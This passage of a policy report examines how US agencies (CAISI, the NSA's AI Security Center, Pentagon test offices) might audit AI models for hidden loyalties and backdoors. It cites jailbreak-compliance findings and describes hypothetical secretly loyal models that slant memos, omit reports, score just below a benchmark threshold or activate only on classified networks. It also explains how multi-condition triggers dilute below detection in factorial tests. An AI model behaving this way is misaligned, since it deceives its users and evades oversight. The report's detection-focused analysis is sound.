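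The DeepSeek V4 evaluation also shows why an auditor should choose its own tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. On these, V4 was about eight months behind. A developer hiding a loyalty would have a stronger reason to pick flattering tests.

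### Agreement with Chinese government narratives

The centre's nearest approach to a loyalty test is a measure of how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's claims. It appeared in two of the centre's evaluations of Chinese models:

| Models | Published | What CAISSI measured | Agreement with party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, resistance to hijacking and misuse | Yes |
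| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability in hacking, software, science and mathematics | Yes, in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability in five fields, cost | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, resistance to hijacking, safeguards | No |
| Kimi K3, with the UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Hacking ability | No |

In the first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These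 results show how easily an outsider could take control of the model, but they don't show whether it already favours anyone.

For the narrative test, CAISI asked the models "politically sensitive questions", as quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for one DeepSeek model, V3.1. It agreed with misleading party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2% to 3%. On those figures, the gap in English is only about twofold, so the fourfold figure overstates the risk for an agency that works in English.

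NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* explains the scoring more fully. Each question comes with a list of party talking points, and the score is the average percentage of them that the model's answers agree with. An answer that agreed with one of four talking points would score 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek report, so the two sets of scores cannot be compared directly.

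The test has some of what a loyalty audit needs. It specifies a possible principal and uses the same questions for models from another country. Without the American models as a baseline, a reader might take a score of 3% as a sign of Chinese influence.

But the test looks for open political bias, which is no secret because China regulates what AI models may say. An agency that bought such a model could find the bias in an afternoon. A secretly loyal model might answer all the test's questions neutrally and still leave a report about a Chinese supplier out of a summary.

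A high score does not show that anyone planted a loyalty, either. *Model Audit* compared commercial models' answers to the same questions about countries, leaders and institutions in English and in Chinese, with a judge picking the more favourable answer in each pair. Every model tested, including the American ones, was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when it answered in Chinese. The most likely explanation is that Chinese-language training text is more favourable to them. A gap between languages is therefore weak evidence of a loyalty unless it is much larger than the gap in comparable models.

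The choice of questions can also hide how far a bias spreads. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, tested models on human rights, opposition and minorities in countries other than China. Kimi switched to party messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whichever country the question was about. A tester who asked only about China would have missed this. For a US agency, this is arguably the more worrying result, because an analyst who asks for a memo on another country's minorities has no particular reason to look for Chinese talking points.

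CAISI could adapt the test to detect other loyalties by replacing the party's talking points with, for example, an AI company chief executive's known views on regulation and competitors. The American models used as the baseline would then include the model under suspicion, so the testers would need to compare models from several companies. Even then, the test would detect only loyalties that show up in a model's stated opinions.

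### Helping federal agencies check what they buy

In March 2026 the centre signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI models. GSA says that under the agreement the centre helps it choose and interpret benchmarks, supplies testing software and advises on trials in real federal work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

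NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that the guidance will cover assessments before an agency adopts a system, and that agencies will get tools to measure its performance afterwards. Measuring after adoption could help detect secret loyalties, because an agency could rerun a fixed set of paired memo tasks after every update.

Both announcements describe tests of performance, security and functionality but don't mention loyalties or backdoors. The agreement is still the most practical way to get CAISI's methods to the officials who sign contracts, since GSA oversees more than $116 billion of federal contracts. If the checklists included a loyalty test, GSA could make that test a condition of sale, which CAISI cannot do by itself.

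### How CAISSI measures up as an auditor

CAISI has the most access to the models that federal agencies are least likely to buy. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, its staff downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on the centre's own servers, but reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services. Some of those American models had their outer safety filters switched off, which made their full abilities easier to measure but did not let the testers see the weights. CAISI could therefore try a backdoor scanner on a Chinese model today, but would need the developer's help to scan the memo assistant.

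The centre is in a better position on security clearances. Its May 2026 agreements allow tests in classified settings, and the NSA and the weapons laboratories in TRAINS have many cleared staff. But these advantages do not automatically give testers access to the secret programmes of the agency using the assistant.

CAISI's published work shows skill in measurement. NIST mentions an Applied Systems team at the centre, and a research project from March 2026 lists a contact for metrology, the science of measurement. The published evaluations of Chinese models do not include a search for hidden motives like the one the AuditBench agent attempted. Staff could practise on test models in which another team had planted loyalties, and the results would show agencies how much to trust a report that finds none.

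Money and leadership limit how quickly the centre could take on this work. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. At $500 each, the 20,000 automated audits described earlier would use up a full year's funding. Automated audits probably cost much less than that, so the centre would likely find it harder to pay for the specialists who choose the tests and investigate the results.

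The centre's leadership has also changed often. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November Raman was still doing both jobs. A loyalty audit would be difficult for a centre without a permanent director, because it could take months and end with an accusation against a powerful company.

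CAISSI's greatest weakness is its limited authority. It cannot demand a model from a developer, and no agency has to act on its findings. Congress has considered giving the centre a firmer legal basis. Two bills from 2024, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, expired when that Congress ended. A newer proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish a testing centre in law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The version in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, would authorise $20 million a year. It would also let the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

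Several of the bill's provisions would help a loyalty auditor. The centre would evaluate defences against model tampering and supply chain attacks, and its director could examine any AI system he or she considered relevant. Developers could agree to classified evaluations. But the bill refers to "malign foreign activity" and has no matching phrase for a principal inside the United States, so a director investigating an American executive would have to rely on the bill's more general powers.

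Testing would also remain voluntary, and the bill would give the director no power to regulate or enforce. The centre could not publish information from a company without that company's consent, and no government body could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. An agency could presumably still decline to buy a model because of a bad result, since purchasing is not regulation. However, the bill does not require the centre to warn buyers. The arrangement would expire after five years.

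One argument for voluntary testing is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. This may well be true of hacking tests, where the developer also wants to know about dangerous abilities. It is less convincing for secret loyalties, because the executive who decides whether to cooperate might be the person the model is secretly loyal to.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In June, after reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the administration to let it continue. The centre's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the following month, but both are Chinese models, which the administration has reason to criticise. H.R. 9363 would do little to prevent the suppression of a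 finding against an American company or official, because the commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director, who could choose not to publish it.

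## The NSA AI Security Center and its two missions

The National Security Agency (NSA) has much of what the Commerce Department's testing centre lacks, including a large cleared workforce, classified computers and a director whose requests AI companies take seriously. But its two missions can conflict, because it intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks while also protecting classified and military US networks. An official who asked the NSA to check the memo assistant would need its protective side to report whatever it found, even if its spying side could use the finding.

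The request would probably go to the NSA's AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced it on 28 September 2023 (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). An NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security problem (Schneier, *NSA AI Security Center*, 2023). The centre brought together the agency's existing AI security work inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (The Record, *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*). The Collaboration Center works with defence contractors and technology companies.

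GovTech's *US Spy Agency to Create AI Security Center, Official Announces* quotes Nakasone describing AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A secret loyalty fits this description well, since the model has learned to serve the wrong person.

The centre's publications are mostly security advice. The NSA (2024) released the earliest in April 2024, for defence contractors and operators of national security systems who use AI built by somebody else. Guidance from the NSA (2025) covers the data used to train and run AI systems, and a May 2026 sheet from the agency covers the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Such advice can make it harder for an outsider to plant a loyalty in a model, but a buyer can't use it to find out whether a particular model already has one.

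More relevant work happens out of public view. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that the AI Security Center works on evaluations with the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, and supplies expertise to an NSA and Cyber Command project on running commercial models on the most highly classified systems. The NSA's centre can draw on a very large agency. Tens of thousands of people work at the Fort Meade, Maryland, compound that holds the NSA's headquarters, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). But that number includes military personnel and contractors in every line of work, so it doesn't show how many people could audit a model.

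### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in testing commercial models on 2 June 2026. His order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) write a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold score.
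2. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. Developers may ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies.
4. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
5. Developers and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

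The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, permit or pre-approval for new models, so developers can keep a model to themselves until they release it. They have less say over the classification. In a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that a company can decline to join the programme but can't refuse the classification. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days for the review, hours before he was due to sign it.

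Thirty days is a short time for a loyalty audit. Finishing the 20,000 automated audits described earlier would mean running nearly 700 a day, and people would still need time to check the suspicious transcripts. The order also does not define "access", so a developer might offer anything from an online service to a copy of the weights.

The benchmark measures hacking ability, so even with more time it would not show whether a model has hidden loyalties. The order does not mention loyalty, hidden objectives or backdoors inside models. Hacking ability also determines which models enter the programme, so a model that hacks badly would never qualify, even if many officials relied on it to draft memos. A secretly loyal model that recognised the benchmark would have a reason to score just below the threshold.

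The order doesn't stop the NSA from running loyalty tests while it has a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects that participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and the results of earlier attack exercises. The training data would be especially useful, because screening it worked better than questioning the model in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. However, the order makes access subject to conditions on use and disclosure, and a developer could presumably insist that testers limit their tests to hacking. The order directs agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but doesn't require anyone to warn the officials who buy the model.

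The NSA wants access to more than the models that are best at hacking. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not say which companies had agreed. The White House had already told developers that the programme would leave out models with downloadable weights. The NSA can still examine those models once they are public, but other people can use them by then too.

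The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than it looks. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, the agency already has some of the leverage a loyalty auditor would need. But developers who give in to private pressure have no published standard to appeal to, and outsiders can't tell whether the pressure concerned hacking, loyalty or something else.

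### What Memorandum 11 adds

Three days after the order, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence that gives the AI Security Center a task of its own. Within 120 days, senior defence, energy and intelligence officials were to use the centre to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI technology. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking models, better data centre security and help with vetting staff.

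Vetting could do more against secret loyalties than the rest of that list. An attacker who wants to corrupt post-training data usually needs an insider. The NSA can learn from intercepted communications that a foreign service has recruited an engineer, which testing the model would not reveal. The agency is less likely to learn that a chief executive has asked a trusted employee to corrupt the data.

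The memorandum also gives the NSA's director two shared tasks. One is to help set basic AI security practices for the defence and intelligence agencies. The other is to act for the defence secretary, who, with the Director of National Intelligence, must submit standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that high-security systems meet requirements. A loyalty test would fit naturally among these methods, although the memorandum doesn't mention one by name. It does require systems to be "steerable", meaning that users can shape their behaviour towards a set of objectives, and a model that quietly pursues a supplier's objectives fails that requirement.

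Two other provisions would strengthen an audit. Agencies must use contracts or other means to prevent any company or adversary from materially changing a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, they can test the model again after every significant update. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Neither provision would expose a loyalty that was already in the model when the agency bought it, unless someone had looked for it.

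On paper, the NSA has a better claim than the Commerce Department's centre to audit models for classified work, because its director is also the "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks and can influence what runs on them. These powers help a civilian department much less if it uses the memo assistant on an ordinary network.

### The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

The case against giving the NSA this job rests largely on its history with encryption, and above all on a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption software uses random numbers to make its keys, and an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NSA staff designed Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST, the agency that now houses the civilian testing centre, included it in a standard in 2006.

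The generator uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In each round it takes a secret number *r* from its internal state. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of the point *rQ*, and it uses a coordinate of *rP* as its next state. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*.

Someone who knows *d* can reconstruct *rQ* from the output and multiply it by *d* to get the generator's next state, which determines every number that follows. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, but this leaves only about 65,000 candidates to try. Everyone else would need to do a calculation too large for any existing computer, so an outsider who examines *P* and *Q* cannot tell whether anybody knows *d*.

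Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to put a weakness into the standard. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. NIST told people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. The NSA has never published a *d*, but in 2015 its former director of research, Michael Wertheimer, called the agency's continued support for the algorithm after 2007 regrettable.

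Others could also reuse the trapdoor. The network equipment maker Juniper had used the same generator with its own value of *Q*. In 2012, intruders replaced that value, which would have let them decrypt traffic passing through the equipment. Juniper did not disclose the change until 2015. An agency takes a similar risk if it leaves a backdoor in an AI model on the grounds that only it knows the trigger.

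Shumow and Ferguson were also able to find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG only because the standard was public. If the NSA writes the accepted method for testing AI models and classifies it, outsiders will be unable to notice gaps in it. The civilian centre's involvement would not necessarily help, because NIST endorsed Dual_EC_DRBG too. But the parallel is limited, because the NSA designed the generator itself and would be auditing models that other people trained. It is also easier to accidentally leave out a test than to accidentally choose two points with a hidden relationship.

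### Separating the missions, then merging them

After Snowden's leaks, President Obama asked five outside experts to review American surveillance. Their report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Defense Department. The group reasoned that staff who find a way into a system may not want anyone to close it. It added that senior managers notice the intelligence that successful spying produces, but successful defence usually leaves them little to notice. It also thought companies and academics would cooperate more readily with an agency that did no spying.

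The government did the opposite in 2016, when the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the defensive directorate with the one that collected signals intelligence. Rogers argued that separating them stopped each from learning what the other knew. In 2019 the agency created the Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defence its own leadership again. The AI Security Center is on the defensive side. Both sides still answer to the same director, who also heads Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

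The review group's point about visible success applies to an AI audit. An analyst who uses a model to get into a foreign ministry's network has a success to show the director. If an auditor spends four months on the memo assistant and finds nothing, the report will attract little interest, and the auditor will probably find it harder to get the best engineers next time.

### Deciding which flaws to disclose

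When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. An interagency board makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. The board includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The NSA provides the board's secretariat, and also submits flaws and argues over whether to disclose them.

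The NSA has a mixed record of disclosing the software flaws it finds. In 2015 it said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the figure did not show how long it had used them beforehand. One flaw it kept, in Microsoft Windows, was the basis for a hacking tool called EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported that the agency used the tool for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. In 2017, criminals and foreign states used it in attacks that disrupted shipping companies and British hospitals. In January 2020, however, the NSA promptly told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit for doing so.

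It is unclear whether this process would cover a hidden loyalty, because its rules concern weaknesses in software and hardware, and a loyalty is a tendency that somebody trained into a model. Under the rules, agreements with private partners may also restrict what the government can disclose, and the NSA would receive covered models through such agreements.

The NSA would be more tempted to stay silent about some kinds of loyalty than others. If its auditors found that a certain project name makes the memo assistant omit reports, and a foreign ministry used the same model, the agency could protect American users by filtering that name out of their prompts and leave the ministry's copy as it was. A broad loyalty that reacts to the model's own reading of a situation would be much harder to filter. The NSA would then have to tell American users to stop using the model or ask the developer to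 retrain it, and either step would make the problem hard to keep secret. The conflict is therefore worst for backdoors, which are also the hidden behaviours that current scanning tools find most easily.

### The agency as a user of Mythos

The NSA is already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on both sides of its work. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Two months later the NSA was using Mythos Preview anyway, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

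The NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems and then looked for weaknesses in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours during a government exercise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Officials also told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, Defense One reports. That use was experimental, and it is not known whether the model has been used in live operations.

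These uses give the NSA a strong reason to look for some loyalties. If Mythos secretly favoured China, for example, it could miss weaknesses in Chinese networks or expose an American operation. The agency has less reason to publicise a loyalty to someone at Anthropic if it might lose a tool it values by doing so. Parts of the NSA have already lost access to Mythos 5 once, during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

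The agency also seems to need Anthropic's help. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA in June 2026. They could explain the model's internals to an auditor better than anyone outside the company, but they would have a conflict of interest if the auditor suspected Anthropic itself.

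### Do attackers make better defenders?

The NSA argues that people who know how to attack systems are the best people to defend them. Nakasone said the agency's expertise qualified it to support AI security across the government, and Rogers gave a similar reason for the 2016 merger.

There is good evidence for part of this. In the 1970s the NSA advised IBM on an encryption standard called DES, and critics suspected that the agency had hidden a weakness in the tables DES uses to scramble data. Around 1990 two academic cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful attack on such ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the attack since 1974 and had made the tables stronger because of it, but kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. However, the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a key so short that in 1998 a purpose-built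 machine found one in less than three days.

Events in December 2026 look similar. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI companies had privately told the NSA about discoveries that affected existing encryption, and that the agency publicly urged users to upgrade without naming the companies or the algorithms. An agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet. At the same time, the NSA was considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant code-breaking result found with AI, according to sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), the security expert Christopher Soghoian complained that "you never know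 whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

Soghoian's complaint shows the weakness in the agency's answer, which addresses the agency's skill but not what it does with its findings. The NSA's knowledge of attacks made DES stronger and Dual_EC_DRBG weaker. Useful defenders also don't have to work for an agency that attacks people, since Shumow and Ferguson worked for a software company.

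The claim about skill also needs some qualification. The NSA's experience of planting hidden access and watching foreign services do the same should help it make informed guesses about principals and triggers. Its experience with networks is less obviously useful for recognising a memo that is slightly too favourable to a supplier. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others want a civilian agency to do the evaluations. Without the NSA's intelligence, though, such an agency would have to guess at foreign principals.

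The government could use the NSA's skill without relying on its discretion by having another body assess the models too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from developers, assess the models first. A second set of cleared experts would make it harder for the NSA to conceal evidence of a hidden loyalty. But these centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision under the proposal.

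## Defense Department test offices and behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also employs thousands of people to test the equipment it buys. These testers already handle classified systems, and unlike the NSA's spying side, they gain nothing by keeping a flaw secret. If the memo assistant ran on a military network, they would be an obvious choice to check it. But most of their experience is with aircraft, radios and missiles, whose faults tend to show up in ordinary use, while a secret loyalty might appear only in a situation the testers never stage.

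### How the department tests what it buys

Defence testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specifications while there is still time to change the design. In operational testing, ordinary service members use the system in conditions as close as possible to a real mission. A radio that reaches 30 kilometres on a test range can still fail operational testing if soldiers can't change its battery in the dark. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, describes operational testing as a check on whether a weapon will be useful in combat.

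The armed services run most of these tests themselves. The Army has a single test command, while the Air Force has separate centres for developmental and operational testing. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. It approves test plans, watches the important tests and gives the defense secretary and Congress its own assessment. Congress created the office in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. The president nominates its director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

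Much of the Defense Department's system for testing weapons would suit a loyalty audit. The director of operational testing can report a failure directly to Congress, and the law mostly keeps a contractor's staff out of the operational tests of its own product. A major weapon can't go into full production until it has been through those tests.

An AI assistant could easily escape this scrutiny, however. The office must oversee programmes above certain cost thresholds, plus any others that its director or the defense secretary designates. In July 2025 the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. Those amounts are well below the thresholds, so the director or the secretary would have to designate the memo assistant for oversight.

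Fast-track purchases often escape the test office's oversight too. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such track, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff feared that the military services would use fast tracks to avoid legally required tests, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

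### The cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he justified the cuts by pointing to redundant work that no law required, and estimated that they would save $300 million a year.

| | Before the order | After it |
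|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per authorised civilian post | About 2 | Nearly 6 |
| Contractor staff | Analysts from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses | None |

The number of filled posts comes from Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Reports from 2025 gave a smaller starting figure, but the cut was severe by either count. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), for example, lists 94 employees before the order, and 30 civilians and 15 service members after it.

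GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects on the remaining staff, who took on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to a contractor's test data for about two months and had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with unrecorded flaws. Staff who can't keep up with testing radar and missiles are unlikely to volunteer to check AI models for hidden loyalties.

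Congress's defence authorisation act for 2026 tells the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and to pay for support from federally funded research centres. In August, members of both armed services committees wrote to Hegseth to complain that the department was not meeting these requirements (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They also objected that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. In June the office was still studying how its workload compared with its staffing.

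The missing reports matter for a loyalty audit because a test office can't force the military to stop using a model. Much of its influence therefore comes from the chance that Congress and the public will read a bad result.

### Test guidance and tools for generative AI

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's adoption of AI and has produced much of its guidance on testing. The office took a new "super intelligence" name in November 2026 with no change in its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

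In 2024 the AI office hired Scale AI to work out how to test language models for military use. The plan was to have people inside the department write questions and good answers, then score models on questions their developers had never seen. Using unseen questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but it would not expose a hidden loyalty unless some of the questions happened to involve the principal's interests.

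The office came closer to a loyalty test in an exercise on military medicine, whose results it announced in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. People who know a job well test situations that an AI specialist would not think of, and a procurement officer might similarly notice a slanted memo about a supplier. But 800 reports are a lot to sort through, and most would concern ordinary mistakes.

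The AI office has also built free software tools for testing, mainly for models that recognise objects in images. Testers can use them to measure, for example, how much fog a drone's camera can cope with. In December 2024, five months before the cuts, the operational test office issued its own manual on testing systems that use AI.

The AI office is not an ideal auditor, because its job is to spread AI through the department. It awarded the four contracts of July 2025 to speed up adoption, and Memorandum 11 requires the department to change its buying procedures to adopt frontier models faster, Horizon reports. If the office's testers found a problem, they would have to recommend delaying a model their own colleagues were trying to deliver.

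### Models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. According to Breaking Defense, the companies were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection, and the department added Oracle a few hours later. It left out Anthropic because of a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

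The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which the department uses for classified work. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had released no meaningful information about the limits its contracts place on these tools. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the contracts let government testers examine the models closely.

Hidden loyalties are more dangerous and harder to detect on classified networks. A slanted summary can do more harm when it reaches a commander planning an operation. If the condition that activates a model's loyalty appears only on those networks, the model could also behave well through months of unclassified testing and then encounter the condition on its first day of secret work. To use a secret name as a fixed trigger, an attacker would need to know it in advance, but a model that judges situations for itself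 would need only to recognise that it was handling real secrets.

### Would an operational test activate a secret loyalty?

The attacker wants a trigger that testers are unlikely to encounter by accident. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, gives the example of a model that sorts soldiers from civilians and has learned to treat anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. A test with a thousand soldiers would miss this if none of them wore the patch. Operational testers choose situations that resemble expected missions, so their tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger.

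They do vary the conditions, and many use a statistical method called design of experiments. The testers list the factors that might affect a result, such as darkness or enemy jamming, and change several at once according to a plan. For the memo assistant, a simple plan could have three factors with two values each:

- The report concerns supplier A or supplier B.
- The reader signs contracts or does not.
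- The news about the supplier is bad or good.

This gives eight combinations. Suppose the model softens its summaries by an amount *d*, but only when a memo to somebody who signs contracts contains bad news about supplier A. Only one of supplier A's four combinations shows the effect, so the average difference between the suppliers is *d*/4. In a balanced plan, if a loyalty appears only when *k* such conditions are met at once, the average effect of any one of them shrinks to *d*/2^(*k*−1). With five conditions it is *d*/16, which the ordinary variation between memos could easily hide.

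A careful analyst could examine each combination of factors separately, but there are soon too many to test. Ten factors with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and testers usually save money by running a small fraction of them, perhaps 64. This works for ordinary equipment because complicated combinations rarely affect its performance. A loyalty that appears only when five of the ten factors have particular values would show up in about two of the 64 runs, where it would look like chance variation in performance.

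Software testers can partly solve this problem by choosing runs so that every combination of any three or four factors appears at least once. Larger combinations require more runs, and the method can't find a condition that involves a factor missing from the list. Intelligence about likely principals would help testers decide which suppliers, officials and countries to include.

Defense Department test offices would also have to start comparing an AI assistant's summaries with the original reports. Operational tests usually measure whether a unit completed its mission. An assistant that slightly softened a warning would pass such a test, because the staff officer who received the summary would still finish the memo on time.

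Operational testing has the advantage of being more realistic than laboratory testing. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran cleanly during them. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads and found that one emitted up to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Real work with real users and files might similarly expose a model that behaves well when it detects a test. But the extra pollution was easier to find than a hidden loyalty would be, because it appeared during much of normal driving and the researchers had an instrument that measured it.

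The military could keep some of this realism by saving prompts from everyday use and rerunning them with the suppliers' names swapped. A portal with more than a million users would produce far more situations than any planned exercise. The testers would need permission to read those prompts, and the swapped versions would still have to make sense.

The test offices would also need to repeat the work whenever the model changed, which may be every few weeks. A test policy built around one large exercise before delivery suits a tank much better than such a model. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the department's test policies, including involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. GAO reports that the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 the department had not carried out any of the 13, according to the letter from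 Senator Warren's office.

### What TrojAI found

Testers could examine the model itself instead of waiting for a mission to activate a hidden behaviour. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of examining models for backdoors, known in the programme as "Trojans".

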